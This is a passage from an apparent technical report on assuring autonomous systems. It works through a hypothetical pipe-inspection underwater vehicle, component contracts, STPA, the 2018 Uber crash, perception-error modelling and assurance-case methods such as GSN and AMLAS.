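This proof assumes that the agent meets its contract. To check that it does, the researchers translated the agent's rules from Soar, a framework for building agents modelled on human thinking, into the language of the model checker nuXmv. They ran 50 queries across two scenarios.

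The whole process, including simulation, exposed nine errors, of which five were in the agent's design, two in the translation and two in the contracts. In one case, the agent recommended a replacement sensor to the pilot without first checking that the sensor was reliable, although its contract required this check. Composition helps here by showing which guarantee the rest of the system relies on, so engineers know what to look for in the agent.

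The link between the two proofs was weak. The contract refers to a recommended sensor, but the agent has no such concept. The researchers therefore checked the nearest equivalent, that the agent does not change sensors until one is faulty and the pilot agrees. They admit that this "is not a perfect semantic match". An agent that switched from one broken sensor to another could satisfy the property they checked. A wrongly declared variable also caused nuXmv to approve properties it should have rejected, until the researchers noticed the error.

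Bhattacharyya and colleagues attribute the mismatch partly to designing the agent and the architecture model in parallel. They recommend building the agent from the contracts instead, which would probably have avoided the mismatch. It would not have solved the problem with the pilot's contract, which specifies that the pilot answers every warning. The researchers left the handling of late and missing answers to future work.

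### Safety as a property of the whole system

Opponents of composition have a more fundamental objection than incomplete contracts, which is that a component is neither safe nor unsafe by itself. For example, an order for full thrust is harmless in open water but dangerous beside a mooring. Reliability is therefore a different property from safety, and perfectly reliable components can still interact in ways that cause an accident.

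The usual example is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which was lost in 1999. The most probable explanation is that sensors in its legs gave a brief false signal as the legs unfolded, which engineers knew could happen. The software registered this as a touchdown and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the surface. The sensors behaved as expected, and the software met its written requirements. Better evidence that either met its own specification would not have saved the lander.

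On this view, contracts cannot solve the problem because engineers write them only for the interactions they have thought of. The problem is worse for autonomous systems, because people use them precisely where nobody can foresee every situation. Contracts also tend to omit the crew, the maintenance schedule and management's deadlines, all of which affect safety. *Verification and Validation for AI-Enabled Autonomy*, a student poster by Lin and Logsdon from a NASA internship, takes the milder position that evidence about a model does not automatically extend to the full autonomous system.

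Defenders of composition can reply that testing the whole system covers only the interactions that occur during the tests, and that a serious attempt at the proof exposes many missing interactions. For example, an engineer trying to prove the 2-metre rule would get stuck at the planner's failure signal, because nothing follows from it. But attempting the proof can expose only problems that involve things in the model. If the model leaves out the crew's radio procedure, the proof can succeed even though the procedure is dangerous.

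### What STPA would change in the plan

Nancy Leveson developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) at MIT as a method for finding dangerous interactions before they happen. Analysts treat safety as a control problem and examine how each command in the system could lead to harm, even if no component fails.

Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. For the pipe vehicle, a loss might be a boat set adrift, and the hazard would be coming within 2 metres of a mooring. The analysts then draw the control structure, which shows who or what controls each part of the system and what information comes back. Here the crew direct the agent, the agent directs the planner, the planner directs the controller, and the guard can overrule them. The drawing also includes the operator's managers, because they set the crew's schedule.

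Next, the analysts consider four ways each order could be unsafe. The table shows these for an order to stop.

| How the order could be unsafe | Example | Change to the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | The planner finds no safe route, and the controller continues along the old one | The agent must order a stop within 0.5 seconds of a failure signal |
| Giving it causes harm | The vehicle stops in a side current, which carries it into a mooring | The controller must hold the vehicle's position after it stops |
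| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The crew's order waits behind survey pictures on the acoustic link | Orders must take priority, and the company tests the link under full load |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The guard releases the vehicle when a rock leaves the sonar beam, though the rock is still close | The guard must keep the vehicle stopped until the crew release it |

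In the last step, the analysts work out why each unsafe order might occur. For example, the controller might continue along the old route because it has no way to learn that the route has become invalid. Fixing this would require a new connection between components, and testing the existing controller would not have revealed that need.

The company would have more requirements, including some for the crew and the communication link, which had no rows in the original plan. It would also have a list of interactions to stage in its integration tests. But it would still need methods to verify each new requirement. A model checker could verify that the agent responds to a failure signal, just as it verifies the battery rule.

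STPA therefore does not replace component evidence. It does not produce a failure rate that a regulator could compare with a limit, and it depends on the analysts' imagination, so they cannot prove that they have found every unsafe order. STPA is most useful before the contracts are written, when adding a requirement is still easy.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which the software kept reclassifying a pedestrian with a bicycle, shows how several separate weaknesses can combine. The main account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

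The car detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, so it would have passed a simple test of detection. But according to the NTSB, each time the software changed her classification, it stopped using the earlier record of her movements to predict her path. It treated her as stationary for some classes and as travelling along a traffic lane for others, when she was walking steadily across the road.

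The design made a correct prediction even less likely. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* quotes the investigators' finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software did not recognise that a bicycle was moving into the car's path until 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed the car to delay emergency braking for one second in such a situation, to avoid braking hard for false alarms. By the end of that second, the car had almost reached the pedestrian.

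Other protections were also missing. The investigators' *Vehicle Automation Report* records that the car maker's own collision-avoidance systems were not active. Streetsblog (2019) reports that Uber had reduced the number of test drivers in each car from two to one five months earlier. Police said the remaining driver had been watching a television programme. Heavy Duty Trucking reports that the NTSB also blamed Uber's "inadequate safety culture".

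This evidence mostly favours the opponents of composition. The perception software failed as a component, because it never identified the victim as a pedestrian. But the braking delay and the rule for discarding old movements both worked as Uber intended, and each might have seemed reasonable to an engineer examining it in isolation.

A good contract between the software components could have exposed part of the problem. The path predictor needed either a stable classification or a record of movement that was kept when the classification changed. If engineers had written down stable classification as an assumption, they would have had to check whether the perception software guaranteed it, and would have found that it did not. No such contract would have addressed the inattentive driver or the decision to remove the second driver.

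### Why accuracy per image is not enough

Tests on single images cannot reveal timing problems, such as a prediction that restarts whenever the object's assigned class changes. They can also make long runs of errors seem far less likely than they are. Suppose a network misses a pedestrian in 5 per cent of images, and the car is in danger only if it misses her in ten consecutive images. The probability of danger then depends almost entirely on how the misses are correlated.

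| Relation between misses | Chance of missing all ten images |
|---|---|
| Independent | 0.05¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 trillion |
| Each miss has an 80% chance of leading to another | 0.05 × 0.8⁹, or about 1 in 150 |
| Fully correlated | 0.05, or 1 in 20 |

The network is 95 per cent accurate in all three rows, so a developer who measured only accuracy could misjudge the danger by a factor of 500 billion.

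Perception errors are rarely independent from one frame to the next. *TRIM* (2026), a study of monitoring object detectors in cars, notes that perception failures often develop gradually as something blocks the view, a sensor degrades or the scene becomes more complex. Its monitor tracks activity inside the network across successive frames, and it distinguished failures better than a matched monitor that examined one frame at a time. That would be unlikely if each frame's errors were unrelated to earlier ones.

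Perception error also depends on the system's state, often more than on time, according to *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025). The pipe vehicle's network might do worse close to the seabed. If a bad estimate then causes the vehicle to sink lower, the next estimate will probably be worse, and the errors will compound.

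Assuming independence does not always do serious damage. *Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pre-trained Perception* (2026) reports a controlled study of an estimator that treated features of a scene as independent, even though a single disturbance could corrupt several of them together. The estimator produced sets of possible states, each with a stated probability of containing the true one, and these probabilities were within 4.4 percentage points of the correct values. However, the sets were up to 4.6 times the necessary size, so a robot using them would have had a needlessly imprecise estimate of its state.

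This is reassuring about errors in different features at one moment, but it does not apply directly to a run of misses over time. The study also gave the estimator the exact error rate for each feature, which developers never have in practice.

Accuracy per image can also make a system look worse than it is. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) rated errors in two driving datasets by their consequences. For a missed object, they calculated how hard the car would have to brake or swerve, and for a phantom object, how much speed it would lose unnecessarily. Between 65 and 93 per cent of errors fell below their thresholds for concern. The researchers chose these thresholds themselves and do not regard the ratings as a substitute for testing perception and control together.

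The pipe-survey company already counts complete encounters instead of single pictures, and it should also record how long each run of misses lasts.

### Joining measured errors to a controller

Researchers can go further by putting a network's measured errors into a model of the system that uses it. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) does this for TaxiNet, a network that Boeing developed for an experimental system to keep aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. TaxiNet uses a camera picture to estimate how far the aircraft is from the line and which way it is pointing.

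The researchers ran the network on 11,108 labelled pictures and counted how often it confused one situation with another, rather than trying to verify the network or describe the camera mathematically. When the aircraft was pointing straight ahead, for example, the network was correct in 4,748 of 7,035 pictures (67.5 per cent) and wrongly reported that the aircraft was pointing left in 30.4 per cent. They then used these frequencies in place of the camera and network, and connected them to simple models of the controller and the aircraft.

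Two consecutive perception errors can lead to failure, and the probability can be calculated from the published figures. If the aircraft is on the centre line and pointing straight ahead, there is a 0.842 × 0.304 = 0.256 chance that the network gets the position right but reports a heading to the left. The controller then turns right, which leaves the aircraft right of the line and pointing right. If the network now reports that the aircraft is on the line and pointing left, which has a probability of 0.339 × 0.107 = 0.036, the controller turns right again and the aircraft exceeds the 35-degree limit. The probability of this failure in two steps is about 0.256 × 0.036 = 0.009, or nearly 1 in 100.

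A probabilistic model checker adds up the probabilities of all such routes. It can cover 30 steps in less than a tenth of a second, because the size of the network does not matter. The result also shows developers which mistakes to fix first. Confusing right with left is much worse for this controller than confusing right with straight ahead, though both mistakes count the same in a simple accuracy score.

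Păsăreanu and colleagues had to make the strong assumptions that the test pictures were independent samples of what the aircraft would see and that conditions would not change over time. They also tried to allow for the limited number of pictures by calculating confidence intervals, but the calculation was so slow that they could not get beyond four steps in two hours.

In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) showed how much the second assumption matters. They split TaxiNet's pictures into bright and dark ones, and found that the network estimated the aircraft's heading correctly in 91.25 per cent of the bright pictures but only 53.87 per cent of the dark ones. They also calculated the worst-case probability that the aircraft would stray too far from the centre line over two stretches of 20 steps each,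 given at least a 90 per cent chance that it started on the line and pointing straight.

| Lighting | Worst-case probability of straying too far |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 0.030 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 |
| Dark throughout | 0.551 |
| All pictures pooled | 0.307 |

The pooled figure assumes that the lighting changes at random from one step to the next, which does not happen on a real taxiway. An airport that relied on it would overestimate the daytime danger tenfold and badly underestimate the danger at night. These high probabilities apply to a simplified model of an experimental system, so they do not show how a finished aircraft would perform.

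Watson and colleagues also give a rule for combining stretches in any order. If every kind of stretch starts from an acceptable range of positions, ends within that range and fails with probability at most ε, then k stretches fail with probability at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. For ten stretches with ε = 0.001, this gives about 0.01. The probabilities can be multiplied because ε is the worst case from any acceptable starting point, including one left by earlier errors. But the model still assumes a fresh error is drawn at every step within a stretch, and a smear on the lens that lasted for the whole stretch would violate that assumption.

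Other researchers have tried to make such models more cautious. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) builds a perception model whose range of possible behaviour includes the real component's, then combines it with a model of the controller and the machine. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) adds a check on whether the evidence still applies in a new environment. It replaces each error probability with an interval and calculates a failure bound for the worst values in those intervals. It then uses data from the new environment to estimate the chance that the error probabilities there fall inside the intervals.

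For the pipe vehicle, the company might be 90 per cent confident that it will fail on no more than 1.2 per cent of missions in a new bay. Reporting this bound is more honest than transferring the old figure without comment. So far, though, Peper and colleagues have tried their method only on an artificial navigation task and a standard exercise in which a simulated car has to climb a hill.

Among these studies, *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* provides the best test of whether evidence about components supports claims about the whole system. In a driving simulator, the car completed all 54 scenarios safely when given perfect information about its surroundings, but only 9 when it used its real perception component. Without equally good evidence about perception, good evidence about the controller was therefore of little use in showing that the whole system was safe.

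The researchers then added a program that corrected the perception component's output to fit its contract. This fixed 33 of the 45 failed scenarios. In the other 12, they found that the perception component had violated the contract, which they had built from data, so their safety proof did not apply. Composition therefore gave no false guarantee in any of the 54 scenarios, but its assumptions failed in more than a fifth of them.

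### A real underwater vehicle

The developers of the DARPA vehicle that inspects pipes and cables worked on the parts and the whole system at once. According to Farrell and colleagues, they used structured diagrams to break down the vehicle's main objective, which was to follow the pipe and avoid obstacles. One kind, the bowtie diagram, places a hazard in the middle, its causes on one side and its consequences on the other, and shows the barriers that block each path. Engineers can use it to see whether two barriers depend on the same sonar.

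The developers also covered concerns that involve several components, such as faults, battery use and changes of plan. Besides verifying the networks and the control loop, they used simulation to check their models. To include uncertainty about the sea, they calculated during operation which states the vehicle could reach next. This partly answers the objection that contracts rely on old assumptions, because the calculation can account for a current that nobody predicted.

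Farrell and colleagues also describe a mine-inspection drone project that included a dependent failure analysis, which looks for links between failures, such as a single cause that disables several components. This analysis would help the pipe-survey company check whether murky water could affect both its network and a backup camera.

Neither summary includes a failure rate for the complete vehicle or a comparison with predictions based on the component evidence. These projects show that engineers can combine both kinds of analysis on real machines, but not how accurate the combined analysis is.

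### Evidence that would settle the dispute

A fair test would require developers to publish their prediction for the whole system before testing it. The pipe-survey company could state its bound of 0.012 and then run 1,000 missions under the stated conditions. It should expect no more than about 12 failures. If there were 25, the bound would almost certainly be wrong, because a system that met it would fail that often in fewer than one in 1,000 such sets of missions.

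Investigators would then sort the failures by cause, as in the proposed study of requirements. The failures most relevant to this dispute are those in which every component met its contract and every assumption held. If these made up a large share, the opponents of composition would be right that better component evidence cannot make such systems safe. If there were none among 100 failures, their true share would probably be below 3 per cent, and it would make sense to spend the money on better contracts and monitors.

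Researchers could also compare the methods directly. One team would write contracts and try to prove that they imply the system requirement, while another applied STPA to the same design with the same budget. A third group would then operate the system and record which of its dangerous interactions each team had predicted. The comparison would need repeating on several systems, because one talented analyst could decide the result of a single trial.

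The pipe-survey company would need 500 days to complete the 1,000 missions with one vehicle running two missions a day. Operators of large fleets could collect the same evidence much sooner if they recorded what happened inside each component and let outsiders see the failures.

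## Combining different kinds of evidence into one argument

The pipe-survey company now has a proof about its planner, a count of missed obstacles from sea trials and a simulation report on its world model. Once the vehicle is in service, the company will also have logs from the runtime guard. None of these alone shows whether the vehicle will stay clear of moorings. An assurance case is a structured argument that links a top claim about a system to the evidence for that claim.

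According to *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018), the US Food and Drug Administration asks makers of infusion pumps to submit an assurance case, and ISO 26262 recommends assurance cases for cars. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) reports that NASA researchers consider them the most suitable way to present arguments about increasingly autonomous systems. It also notes that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance on machine learning does not explicitly mention them.

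### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), of the consultancy Adelard, use a notation called Claims, Arguments, Evidence. A claim is a statement about the system. Evidence is a fact, such as a test result. An argument explains why the evidence, or a set of smaller claims, justifies the claim above it. A claim the writers accept without support is an assumption. The notation allows only five kinds of step.

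| Step | What it does | Example for the pipe vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Concretion | Makes a vague claim precise | "Keeps clear of obstacles" becomes "stays 2 metres from them" |
| Decomposition | Splits a claim into smaller ones | The 2-metre rule becomes a claim about each component |
| Substitution | Replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about an equivalent thing | Tests on one vehicle support a claim about an identical one |
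| Calculation or proof | Derives a value or a theorem | 3.0 − 0.6 − 0.4 = 2.0 metres |
| Evidence incorporation | Connects a claim to a fact | A record of sea trials supports a claim about the miss rate |

Each step needs a side claim to justify it. Substitution needs the claim that the two vehicles are equivalent in every way that matters. Decomposition needs the claim that the components' contracts together ensure the rule is met, and whether they do is the disputed question of composition. Writers often leave side claims out of the diagram to save space, so a reviewer should ask for them first.

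A defeater is a reason why the argument might fail. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that the claim is false, such as a diver's film of the vehicle scraping a rock. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim. For example, if every sea trial took place in calm summer water, the vehicle may be safe in winter, but the trials do not show it. The company could answer this defeater by running winter trials or by limiting its claim to calm summer water.

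### A short case for the 2-metre rule

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is another widely used notation. It calls claims goals, steps in the argument strategies and pieces of evidence solutions, and it also records context, assumptions and justifications. The developers of the real pipe-following vehicle that Farrell and colleagues describe used GSN. Engineers normally draw GSN as a diagram, but an indented list can hold the same content:

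- Goal 1: The vehicle comes within 2 metres of an obstacle on no more than 1.2 per cent of missions.
  - Context: Each mission meets ten obstacles at least 0.3 metres wide, on seabed of a type found in the survey area. The pipe and the seabed beneath it do not count.
  - Assumption: The sonar works, and the current stays below 0.5 metres per second.
  - Strategy: Argue from the contracts of five components and add up their failure rates.
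    - Justification: 3.0 − 0.6 − 0.4 = 2.0 metres, and 1.0 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.2 per cent.
    - Goal 2: The network misses fewer than 1 obstacle in 1,000.
      - Solution: 2,995 encounters, drawn at random by outside assessors, without a miss.
    - Goal 3: The world model places reported obstacles within 0.6 metres on at least 99.9 per cent of missions.
      - Solution: Worst-case error calculation, simulation, and trials among objects at surveyed positions.
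    - Goal 4: The planner keeps every route 3.0 metres from mapped obstacles or signals failure.
      - Solution: Machine-checked proof.
    - Goal 5: The decision agent orders a stop within 0.5 seconds of a failure signal.
      - Solution: Model-checking result, including timing.
    - Goal 6: The controller stays within 0.4 metres of the route, and stops when ordered, on at least 99.9 per cent of missions.
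      - Solution: Proof from the equations of motion, and tank tests.

When the company writes the assurance case, it finds a weakness in its plan. The plan accepts the world model if no error exceeds 0.6 metres in the agreed scenarios, but the case must state a failure rate. Showing 99.9 per cent reliability from trials alone would take about 3,000 independent missions without a failure, according to the failure-free test formula. The company must run many more trials, argue that its scenarios include the worst conditions, or accept a higher failure rate in the top goal.

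The assurance case omits the robustness proofs for the sonar network because no goal depends on them. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher et al., 2020) goes further, concluding that robustness around individual inputs is no evidence that a system is robust. The paper recommends using the assurance case to decide what each method is for. For the pipe vehicle, the proofs could answer only a narrow defeater about sensor noise. If nobody raises that defeater, the specialist's time is better used on other work.

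The same report advises that a case should cover the system and its environment, how much trust people need to place in the system, whether it is fit for initial use, and whether it will stay fit as conditions change. The list above covers only the vehicle's first use.

### AMLAS for the network and SACE for the vehicle

The University of York has published a method for each level of the argument. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) gives a process and reusable argument patterns for a learned component. Its six stages would apply to the sonar network as follows.

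| Stage | Work on the sonar network |
|---|---|
| Scoping | Take the requirement from the vehicle's engineers: report obstacles before they come within 8 metres |
| Requirements | Set measurable targets, such as a miss rate for each seabed type |
| Data | Show that the pictures cover the survey area, and keep the test pictures separate |
| Learning | Record how the developers designed and trained the network, and why |
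| Verification | Run the assessors' 2,995 encounters |
| Deployment | Check the network on the vehicle's own sonar and processor |

The last stage would catch the slow processor that added 1.5 seconds to the vehicle's response. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to a learned component in a car's emergency braking system for pedestrians, and reports that following the method produces 34 pieces of safety evidence. That is a lot of paperwork for a small company with one network. Chance and colleagues note that AMLAS safety requirements always concern performance and robustness, and that the method covers only supervised learning that finishes before the component enters service. A network that kept learning at sea would therefore fall outside it.

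SACE (Safety Assurance of autonomous systems in Complex Environments) covers the whole system. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024) describes it as an iterative method with eight stages, in which engineers derive safety requirements by analysing the system in its environment. The paper adapts SACE's principles to systems that exist only as concepts, so that developers can judge whether a design is feasible before spending much on it.

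The component's requirement links the two methods. The company would use SACE to derive the 8-metre detection requirement from the moorings. AMLAS starts from that requirement and produces a finished argument for Goal 2, which the engineers insert into the case for the vehicle. If the network cannot meet its target, they return to SACE and change the design, perhaps by lowering the top speed so that 6 metres is enough. This process does not catch a mistake in the original requirement, because AMLAS can justify a network only against the requirement the engineers supply.

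### The Adelard templates

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues wrote five templates for Dstl to help developers build assurance arguments for autonomous systems that include machine learning. The templates cover safety requirements, hazard analysis, a monitor architecture, a learned sensor and changes over time. The team intends them as scaffolding for the user's own thinking, not as forms to fill in.

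The sensor template supports its claim with evidence of how the sensor performed in real and simulated trials and of how its developers built and checked it, including whether their data were adequate. For the pipe vehicle, a good record at sea would be more convincing if the company could also show that its training pictures included every type of seabed in the survey area.

In the monitor template, three guards monitor the surroundings, the system's health and its behaviour. After considering defeaters, Bloomfield and colleagues expanded the side claim that justifies combining the guards. The pipe vehicle needs a similar side claim because its guard's rules for rocks and for a low battery can apply at the same time.

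Officials and outside experts from the United States and Germany reviewed parts of the templates at two workshops. Such reviews can reveal gaps in the templates, but they cannot show that a developer who uses the templates will build a safer vehicle.

### Putting numbers on confidence

The authority might want a single figure for its confidence in the case. That figure would differ from the 1.2 per cent failure rate in Goal 1, which is a limit on how often the vehicle breaks the 2-metre rule if the claim is true. Doubt is the probability that the argument has failed to establish the claim.

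Suppose the assessors have 5 per cent doubt about each of the five component goals, and the top goal needs all five. If nothing is known about how the doubts are related, they may never overlap, so the guaranteed confidence is only

1 − (5 × 0.05) = 0.75, or 75 per cent.

If the company is 95 per cent confident in each of the five goals and the doubts are independent, its confidence that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or about 77 per cent. If the goals are either all true or all false, it is 95 per cent. To guarantee 95 per cent without knowing how the doubts are related, the company would have to reduce the doubt about each goal to 1 per cent. An argument that depends on more claims therefore needs stronger evidence for each one.

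Separate lines of argument reduce the overall doubt. For obstacles straight ahead, the guard provides a second argument, because it stops the vehicle even if the network has missed the rock. If each argument has 10 per cent doubt and they are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent.

However, both arguments assume that the obstacle returns a usable sonar echo. If there is a 5 per cent chance that this assumption is wrong, the combined doubt cannot fall below 5 per cent, no matter how good the rest of each argument is. If each argument has 10 per cent doubt, including the doubt about the echo, the combined doubt is about 5.3 per cent. The company would gain more from testing echoes off nets and ropes than from adding a third sonar-based argument.

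The inputs to this arithmetic are hard to justify. The 95 per cent confidence from the sea trials describes the test, not the probability that this particular network is good enough. Suppose that one candidate network in ten is good and misses only 1 obstacle in 10,000, while the other nine are bad and miss 1 in 1,000. A good network passes the trials 74 per cent of the time and a bad one 5 per cent, so a network that passes has only a 62 per cent chance of being good. If half the candidates were good, that chance would be 94 per cent, so the conclusion assessors can draw from the same trials depends on what they had reason to believe beforehand.

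Proofs are no easier to convert, because nobody has good statistics on how often, in projects like this one, models are wrong, tools have bugs, or formulas misstate the requirement.

### The qualitative approach of Assurance 2.0

The Adelard templates follow Assurance 2.0, an approach that concentrates on the reasoning. People writing an assurance case look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the argument, and change the argument or the system in response. They continue until they judge that no significant doubt remains. Bloomfield and colleagues call the "calculus of confidence" a research topic and expect assessors in many situations to reach a qualitative conclusion, such as "adequate".

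This avoids inventing numbers and makes people discuss what could be wrong. If an assessor writes "no trials in winter" beside the network's goal, the company knows what to fix, which it would not learn from "5 per cent doubt". But a word such as "adequate" hides how doubts accumulate. If five goals are each rated adequate, the top goal seems adequate too, although the calculation above shows that five small doubts can add up to a large one.

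A sensible company would use defeaters to improve the case and arithmetic to test it, trying several values for each doubt to see which ones change the conclusion. If the shared echo assumption has the largest effect at every plausible value, the company can spend money on it without agreeing on an exact figure. The authority should not decide whether to grant a licence based on the difference between 94 and 95 per cent in a calculation.

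### When the methods disagree

A case may also have to accommodate conflicting evidence. In *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, Webster, Western and colleagues (2016) applied three methods to the same task and worked out why the results differed. BERT 2, a humanoid robot in Bristol, had to hand a table leg to a person. It was supposed to let go only if its sensors indicated that the person was looking at the leg, had a hand on it and was pulling gently. At least 95 per cent of handovers had to succeed for factory use, and at least 60 per cent for research use.

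| Method | First result | Main reason for the difference | Result after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic model checking | 100.0% | The model left out dropped legs and let the sensors keep trying for up to 100 seconds | 88.0% |
| Simulation with the robot's real control code | 80 of 100 | The simulated hand dropped the leg far too often | 439 of 500 (87.8%) |
| Experiment with ten volunteers | 88 of 100 | | 88 of 100 |

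The simulation came second and showed that the robot could drop the leg, which nobody had considered when building the formal model. In a separate test on the real hardware, the robot dropped the leg in 3 of 100 attempts, far below the simulator's drop rate of 20 per cent. In the 100 handovers to volunteers, the robot dropped the leg twice, failed to sense the person's pull seven times and failed to locate the person's hand three times.

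The researchers then corrected the other methods. They gave the simulator more realistic weights and materials, made its motion tracking lose the leg in 3.1 per cent of readings, and adjusted the person's pull by trial and error until the failure rate was about right. Entering the measured sensor rates in the formal model changed almost nothing, because the sensors could still try again. Allowing each sensor only one reading per handover reduced the success rate to 90.0 per cent. Adding dropped legs reduced it to 88.2 per cent, and adding a rare software crash to 88.0 per cent.

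The final agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The formal result is just the product of the measured success rates:

(1 − 7/98) × (1 − 3/98) × 0.98 × 0.998 = 0.880

Three of those four factors come from the same 100 handovers, so the model was bound to come out close to 88 per cent. The experiment is consistent with a true rate from about 80 to 94 per cent, and the model's agreement to within 0.2 percentage points does not narrow that range. The experiment alone rules out the 95 per cent success rate that the factory requires. A better check would have been to predict the success rate in new conditions and then test the prediction in a second experiment.

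Comparing the methods was still worthwhile, because each found something the others could not. The software crash occurred once in 500 simulations, and if the real robot crashes equally often, 100 handovers would have had only an 18 per cent chance of showing it. The experiment exposed a fault in the simulator's test of whether the robot hands over the leg when the person is ready. The robot passed all 446 simulated checks but failed 10 of 98 real ones, because the simulator counted the person as ready only when the robot's sensors indicated it.

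If three methods still disagree, giving 92, 93 and 98 per cent, Webster and colleagues suggest claiming at least 92 per cent. This is reasonable only if the methods do not share an omission. If none of the three includes worn fingers on the robot's hand, for example, even the lowest figure could be too high.

### Cases that change with the system

An assurance case goes out of date whenever the system or its surroundings change. *ACCESS* (2024) proposes developing the system around an evolving case. It demonstrates the method on an underwater vehicle, where the evidence includes formal verification of the vehicle's safety controller.

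Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, automate part of this updating. Whenever an engineer saves a file of formal properties, their plug-in, PRISM2GSN, runs the PRISM model checker and writes a new GSN argument with a goal for each property, its formula as context and the result as the solution. Engineers can then tag the goals, for example to record the cost of renewing the evidence or to link a goal to a runtime monitor. In the full design, a goal would reopen if a monitor detected a broken assumption or if the goal's confidence score fell below a threshold such as 0.95.

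The researchers tried the plug-in on an illustrative nuclear inspection robot that visits four points in a store. A safety controller slows the robot if radiation reaches a warning level and halts it at a critical level. A second tool, FDR4, explored the controller's 209 states and showed that it could never get stuck. Only the design-time part of the framework exists so far. Engineers still insert the tags and link the FDR4 results by hand, and the researchers leave learned components to future work.

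Automatic updating prevents copying errors, but it also carries a badly written property into the case. One property for the inspection robot is supposed to guarantee that warning-level radiation always triggers the slow mode, but its formula requires every mission to eventually reach a state with both warning-level radiation and the slow mode. A robot that met no radiation would violate this formula without doing anything wrong. The plug-in cannot detect such a mismatch, so a person still has to compare each formula with its goal.

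*IDDMBSE* (Baras, Damera and colleagues, 2026) describes a toolset that includes VERITAS, which combines three kinds of verification. Model checkers and theorem provers examine formal models, simulation campaigns estimate failure rates where formal models are impractical, and monitors watch the running system. A design counts as assured only if it passes all three.

Baras and colleagues demonstrated VERITAS on robot task plans and on a team of three simulated ground robots. An optimisation program planned routes to satisfy each robot's requirement, and VERITAS then measured the margin by which each robot's actual route met or missed that requirement. Two robots scored 0.199 and 0.999. The third scored −0.04, so VERITAS detected that it had narrowly broken its requirement despite the plan. However, one score per robot is not enough to estimate a failure rate, and the demonstration does not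 include a complete assurance case.

All three parts of VERITAS take their requirements from the same system model. This makes evidence easy to trace, but an error in one of those requirements will carry into the proof, the simulation and the monitor. Webster and colleagues make a similar point about running proofs and tests on one formal model, and cite a team that built its simulator and formal model separately for this reason. The company could keep its evidence traceable and still build its models separately by keeping one list of requirements and asking different people to formalise it for each method.

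### What to renew after retraining

When the company retrains its sonar network, it has to replace only the evidence that relied on the network's behaviour.

| Evidence | After retraining | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate and length of runs of misses | Repeat in full, with encounters the developers have not used | The new network may miss rocks the old one found |
| Robustness proofs | Repeat any that the case uses | They apply to the old parameters |
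| World model's error calculation | Keep | It depends on the sonar and navigation sensors |
| World model's simulations and trials | Repeat those that use the network's labels | Different labels may lead it to merge two rocks |
| Checks of the agent, planner and controller | Keep | Their contracts and software have not changed |
| Proof of the guard's logic | Keep | The guard does not use the network's labels |
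| Guard's miss rate on obstacles the network misses | Repeat | The new network may fail on different obstacles |
| Time from echo to braking | Measure again | The new network may run more slowly |
| Rate of guard interventions in service | Start a new count | The old rate describes the old network |

The table assumes that only the network has changed. If the company retrained it to work over a new type of seabed, the operating conditions have changed too, and the guard's echo tests and the world model's trials need extending. Bloomfield and colleagues point out in their road-vehicle report that faults in the software libraries that process training data can also affect a network's accuracy. A library update therefore requires a new check even if the pictures are the same.

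Adelard's template for changes adds an easily forgotten claim, that the company has deployed the change correctly. The evidence from passing 2,995 encounters doesn't apply to the vehicle if a technician then loads last month's network onto it.

### Confirmation bias and the Nimrod Review

People who write an assurance case usually want the system approved. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* lists confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support and overlook contrary evidence, among the published criticisms of assurance cases. The others are that writers get too little guidance on building good arguments, that the value of a case depends on the regulatory culture, and that cases handle uncertainty badly.

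The best-known example is the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft. In 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the aircraft's safety case should have revealed the fire hazard. A widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades undermined the work, which became largely a paperwork exercise but still reassured people.

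Defenders of safety cases reply that this one was bad but the method is sound. Haddon-Cave himself wanted safety cases to be shorter and to focus on risk, and did not recommend abolishing them. A written argument also gives critics specific claims to challenge. If the company states that its test encounters are representative, an outsider can ask whether they include winter conditions, but nobody outside can question that assumption if an engineer never writes it down.

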